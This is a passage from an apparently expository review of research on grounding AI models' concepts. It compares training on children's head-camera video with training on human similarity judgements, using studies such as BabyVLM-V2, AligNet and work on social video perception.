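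The test was narrow, though. Its images of balls and kitchens came from the same child's surroundings, so a model could do well by learning what that family's kitchen looks like. The 2024 model had only modest success with 64 categories of images from outside the child's videos. Choosing the right frame for "kitchen" also doesn't show that a model treats kitchens and dining rooms as more alike than kitchens and bathrooms.

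In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model from scratch on SAYCam and tested it on tasks adapted from a standard assessment of young children. After further training on examples of the tasks, it scored 96.4% at matching objects by their left-right orientation and 92.8% at spotting small visual differences. It scored 32.4% on picture vocabulary, which involved choosing which of four pictures matched a word. Adult volunteers scored 91.8%, and guessing gives 25%. The wrong pictures were often related to the right one in meaning or sound, which makes this test harder than Vong and Lake's.

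Parents often talk about things the camera doesn't show, but part of the difficulty seems to lie in the model, the training method or the small amount of data. Wang and colleagues had already discarded the clips in which the words and pictures seemed unrelated. When they replaced the remaining speech with captions written by GPT-4o, the picture vocabulary score rose only to 34.3%.

The experiments in *EgoBabyVLM*, however, suggest that the speech is a large part of the problem. The researchers scored how well words and pictures match in each dataset. The score is 0 if an existing model can't tell the real pairings from shuffled ones, and 1 if it can separate them completely. They then trained CLIP-like models on similar amounts of data from each source.

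| Training data | Match between words and pictures | Accuracy on word tests | Accuracy on word and grammar tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView, children's head cameras | 0.06 | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Ego4D, adults' head cameras | 0.04 | 50.2% | 50.8% |
| Instructional web videos | 0.42 | 60.6% | 56.1% |
| Captioned photos | 0.97 | 68.8% | 66.5% |

Guessing gives 50% on these tests, so the models trained on head-camera footage learned almost nothing about which words go with which pictures. Models trained on captioned photos still scored 61.2% when three quarters of the captions had been reassigned, so the accidental mismatches between people's speech and the footage seem worse than quite severe deliberate ones. Someone cooking alone rarely mentions the knife in their hand, and in the footage with speech, utterances averaged only four or five words.

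Vong and Lake's better results are compatible with this, because they tested common nouns on frames from the same child's videos, while the newer tests include rare words and grammar. Both studies suggest that a model learning from raw footage can learn the names of a few familiar things but can't yet acquire a vocabulary. Infants can, perhaps because they follow a speaker's gaze and pointing, and remember what people were talking about a minute ago.

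Adding words to these models did not improve their visual representations either. The image encoder trained on Ego4D scored 53.0% on object recognition before it learned from speech and 52.9% afterwards. In a second design, which learned by generating the words, the score fell to about 35%. Learning from pictures rarely improved the text encoders.

These studies don't show whether first-person video would help a model that already knows the words, as any laboratory's model would today, because their footage had to supply both the pictures and the vocabulary. A more useful test would take two copies of a trained image-text model and train one further on head-camera video and the other on the same amount of web video. A difference might show up in how well the copies match people's ratings of touch and movement, since captions convey little about either. If the copies did equally well even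 on those ratings, there would be little reason to prefer first-person footage.

### Training on people's judgements

The most direct way to make a model group things as people do is to collect people's groupings and train on them, but human judgements cover few pictures. A powerful vision model fine-tuned directly on the THINGS choices soon overfits, learning the peculiarities of those few thousand images, and forgets many of its earlier skills.

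Lampinen and Greff describe how Google DeepMind's method, AligNet, gets around this in three steps. The researchers first freeze SigLIP, an image-text model, and train a small adapter on top to reproduce the human choices. They then use this adapted model, the teacher, to answer millions of odd-one-out questions about a million new images. Finally, they train other vision models, the students, to match the teacher's answers. Because there are so many different images, this training can reorganise a student's whole representation without overfitting.

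Asked to pick the odd one out of a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because of superficial features such as the background colour. AligNet moves pictures of two dogs closer together in a model's representation, and pictures of an owl and a truck further apart. The student models agreed with people substantially more often on several tests, including a new set of human choices. They also became better at learning a category from a single image and at handling unfamiliar kinds of image. When a student model was unsure of an answer, people tended to take longer over it.

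The new human choices are important evidence, because without them a student could score well just by copying the teacher's mistakes. But no person judged most of the million images. If SigLIP misrepresents an upside-down mug on a drying rack, the adapter may not correct the error, and the students would then learn it. AligNet also depends on language, because it combines what SigLIP learned from captions with a much smaller amount of direct human judgement.

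#### Social scenes

Human judgements can also affect how well a video model represents interactions between people. For *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2026) collected 49,484 odd-one-out choices from 245 people about 250 three-second clips of two people. They used the choices about 200 clips to fine-tune several video models, changing less than 2% of each model's parameters, and tested the models on the other 50 clips.

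The table shows how much of the variation in people's similarity judgements each system explained (R²).

| System | R² |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 before fine-tuning | 0.058 |
| Best video model without fine-tuning | 0.124 |
| Text model given only captions of the clips | 0.134 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 fine-tuned to match the text model | 0.123 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 fine-tuned on human choices | 0.165 |
| Ceiling, given how much people disagree | 0.213 |

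Before fine-tuning, a text model without access to the clips matched people better than any of the vision models. This is strong evidence for the argument from language, because the people saw no captions. A caption can distinguish friends boxing for fun from strangers fighting, even when the movements look much the same. But V-JEPA 2.1 matched people better than the text model did after fine-tuning on human choices, though not after fine-tuning on the text model's similarities, so people's judgements contained something that the captions lacked.

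The gain also extended to very different material. Garcia and Isik trained a simple classifier on the model's representations to recognise how two animated geometric shapes were interacting. Fine-tuning the model on human choices raised the classifier's accuracy from 55% to 81%, close to the human agreement level of about 83%, and did not worsen the model's performance on ordinary action recognition.

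Garcia and Isik conclude that the untuned models already held enough information about social life, and that human choices made it usable. If this is true of other concepts, a project could get human-like groupings by adjusting a model trained on web video, without changing the footage. But the test was small. All the clips came from one collection, and the participants, recruited through an American university, had an average age of 19.5, so the model may have learned students' social judgements.

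#### Cost, coverage and fitting only the test

Human judgements are cheap to collect. If a choice about three short clips takes 15 seconds and participants earn US$15 an hour, Garcia and Isik's dataset took about 206 hours of work and cost US$3,100 in wages. At five seconds a choice and the same pay, the 4.7 million THINGS choices would cost about US$98,000, and researchers can already use them. By comparison, the lowest estimate for a million hours of usable head-camera video was US$2 million.

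For language models, a small set of human ratings may be enough. *Large Language Models Without Grounding* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning on 2,000 human ratings substantially improved a model's estimates of the age at which people learn a word, and presents such fine-tuning as an alternative to training on several kinds of data. But learning to rate "cup" as something people handle does not teach a model to see whether someone could pick up a particular cup.

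A researcher can also collect exactly the judgements that an application needs, for example by asking people whether a butter knife counts as a knife. Video doesn't offer this control, but it includes things nobody thought to ask about, and a safety researcher might worry most about those. A researcher who collects only judgements about kitchen objects will not discover that a model fails to treat an open window as dangerous for a toddler.

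The other risk is that training on a test improves the score without improving the concept. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) found a version of this in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, after transforming existing models' representations to agree with the THINGS choices. When they aimed mainly at agreement, only 12.2% of ImageNet photos kept the same nearest neighbour. These models matched people's similarity judgements better but were worse at learning from a few examples and at spotting unusual images.

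THINGS mostly tests broad categories, so training on it does little to preserve the difference between two breeds of dog, or between a real knife and a toy one. When the researchers added a penalty for disturbing the local arrangement, 76.3% of photos kept their nearest neighbour, and agreement with people was only slightly lower. The penalty preserves distinctions the model already makes, whether or not people make them too.

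If a model became more human-like after training only on first-person video, the result would be more convincing than if it had learned from the answers to the human test. Researchers who train on human judgements can get part of this benefit by testing on new types of question and image, as with the newly collected choices for AligNet and the animated shapes for the social model.

Researchers could also combine the two methods by showing people Ego4D frames of half-hidden and upside-down objects, collecting a few tens of thousands of choices, and training an AligNet-style teacher on them. This would extend human judgements to such objects for perhaps a few thousand dollars in wages. If it worked with an ordinary web-trained encoder, pretraining on head-camera video would be hard to justify for these objects.

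### Heavy, within reach, fragile and promise

A language model can learn a lot from text about what is *heavy*, including that anvils are heavy and that a heavy ring weighs less than a light suitcase. But it can't tell whether the cardboard box in front of a robot holds books or cushions, and a photo doesn't show this either until someone lifts the box. Video shows a slow lift or a second hand coming to help. A head camera usually misses the wearer's bent back, though, so a camera across the room might show more. Human judgements based on photos would record only how heavy things look. The easiest solution for a robot is to measure the load on its own arm.

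The concept *within reach* is the best example for the video proposal. It describes a relation between a particular body and a particular place, which captions rarely mention, and head-camera footage is full of hands that reach things or fall short. But a robot that has to keep medicine away from a toddler needs to know how far the toddler can reach, and footage of adults at work will mostly teach it how far adults can. BabyView would be more suitable because its footage comes from cameras worn by young children. A conventional system might also work by estimating distances and looking up the length of a toddler's arm, though it could overlook a chair that the toddler can climb on. To compare the methods, researchers could show people frames from a child's camera, ask what the child could get hold of within a minute, and check each method's answers against theirs.

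An object can be *fragile* without ever breaking, and footage rarely shows one break. If a camera wearer breaks something once every 500 hours, Ego4D contains about seven breakages. The way people put down a wine glass or carry eggs provides more evidence, and a network that predicts hand movements might learn from it. For familiar objects, this adds little to what a network can learn from text, since people often write about glass and eggs breaking. It could be more useful for an object the network can't name, such as a child's half-finished model aeroplane, if the footage shows someone handling it gently. Human judgements of fragility are also easy to collect, since people can look at three objects and say which one they would least like to drop.

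Video is of almost no use for learning *promise*, which, like consent, depends mostly on what people have said to each other. A language model can learn far more from text, which describes promises that people made, kept, broke and were excused from. The free-listing results suggest that it may still rely too much on related words such as "oath" and too little on how it feels to be let down. More kitchen footage would not correct that, but human judgements might if researchers asked people to compare short stories about a broken promise, an honest mistake and a lie.
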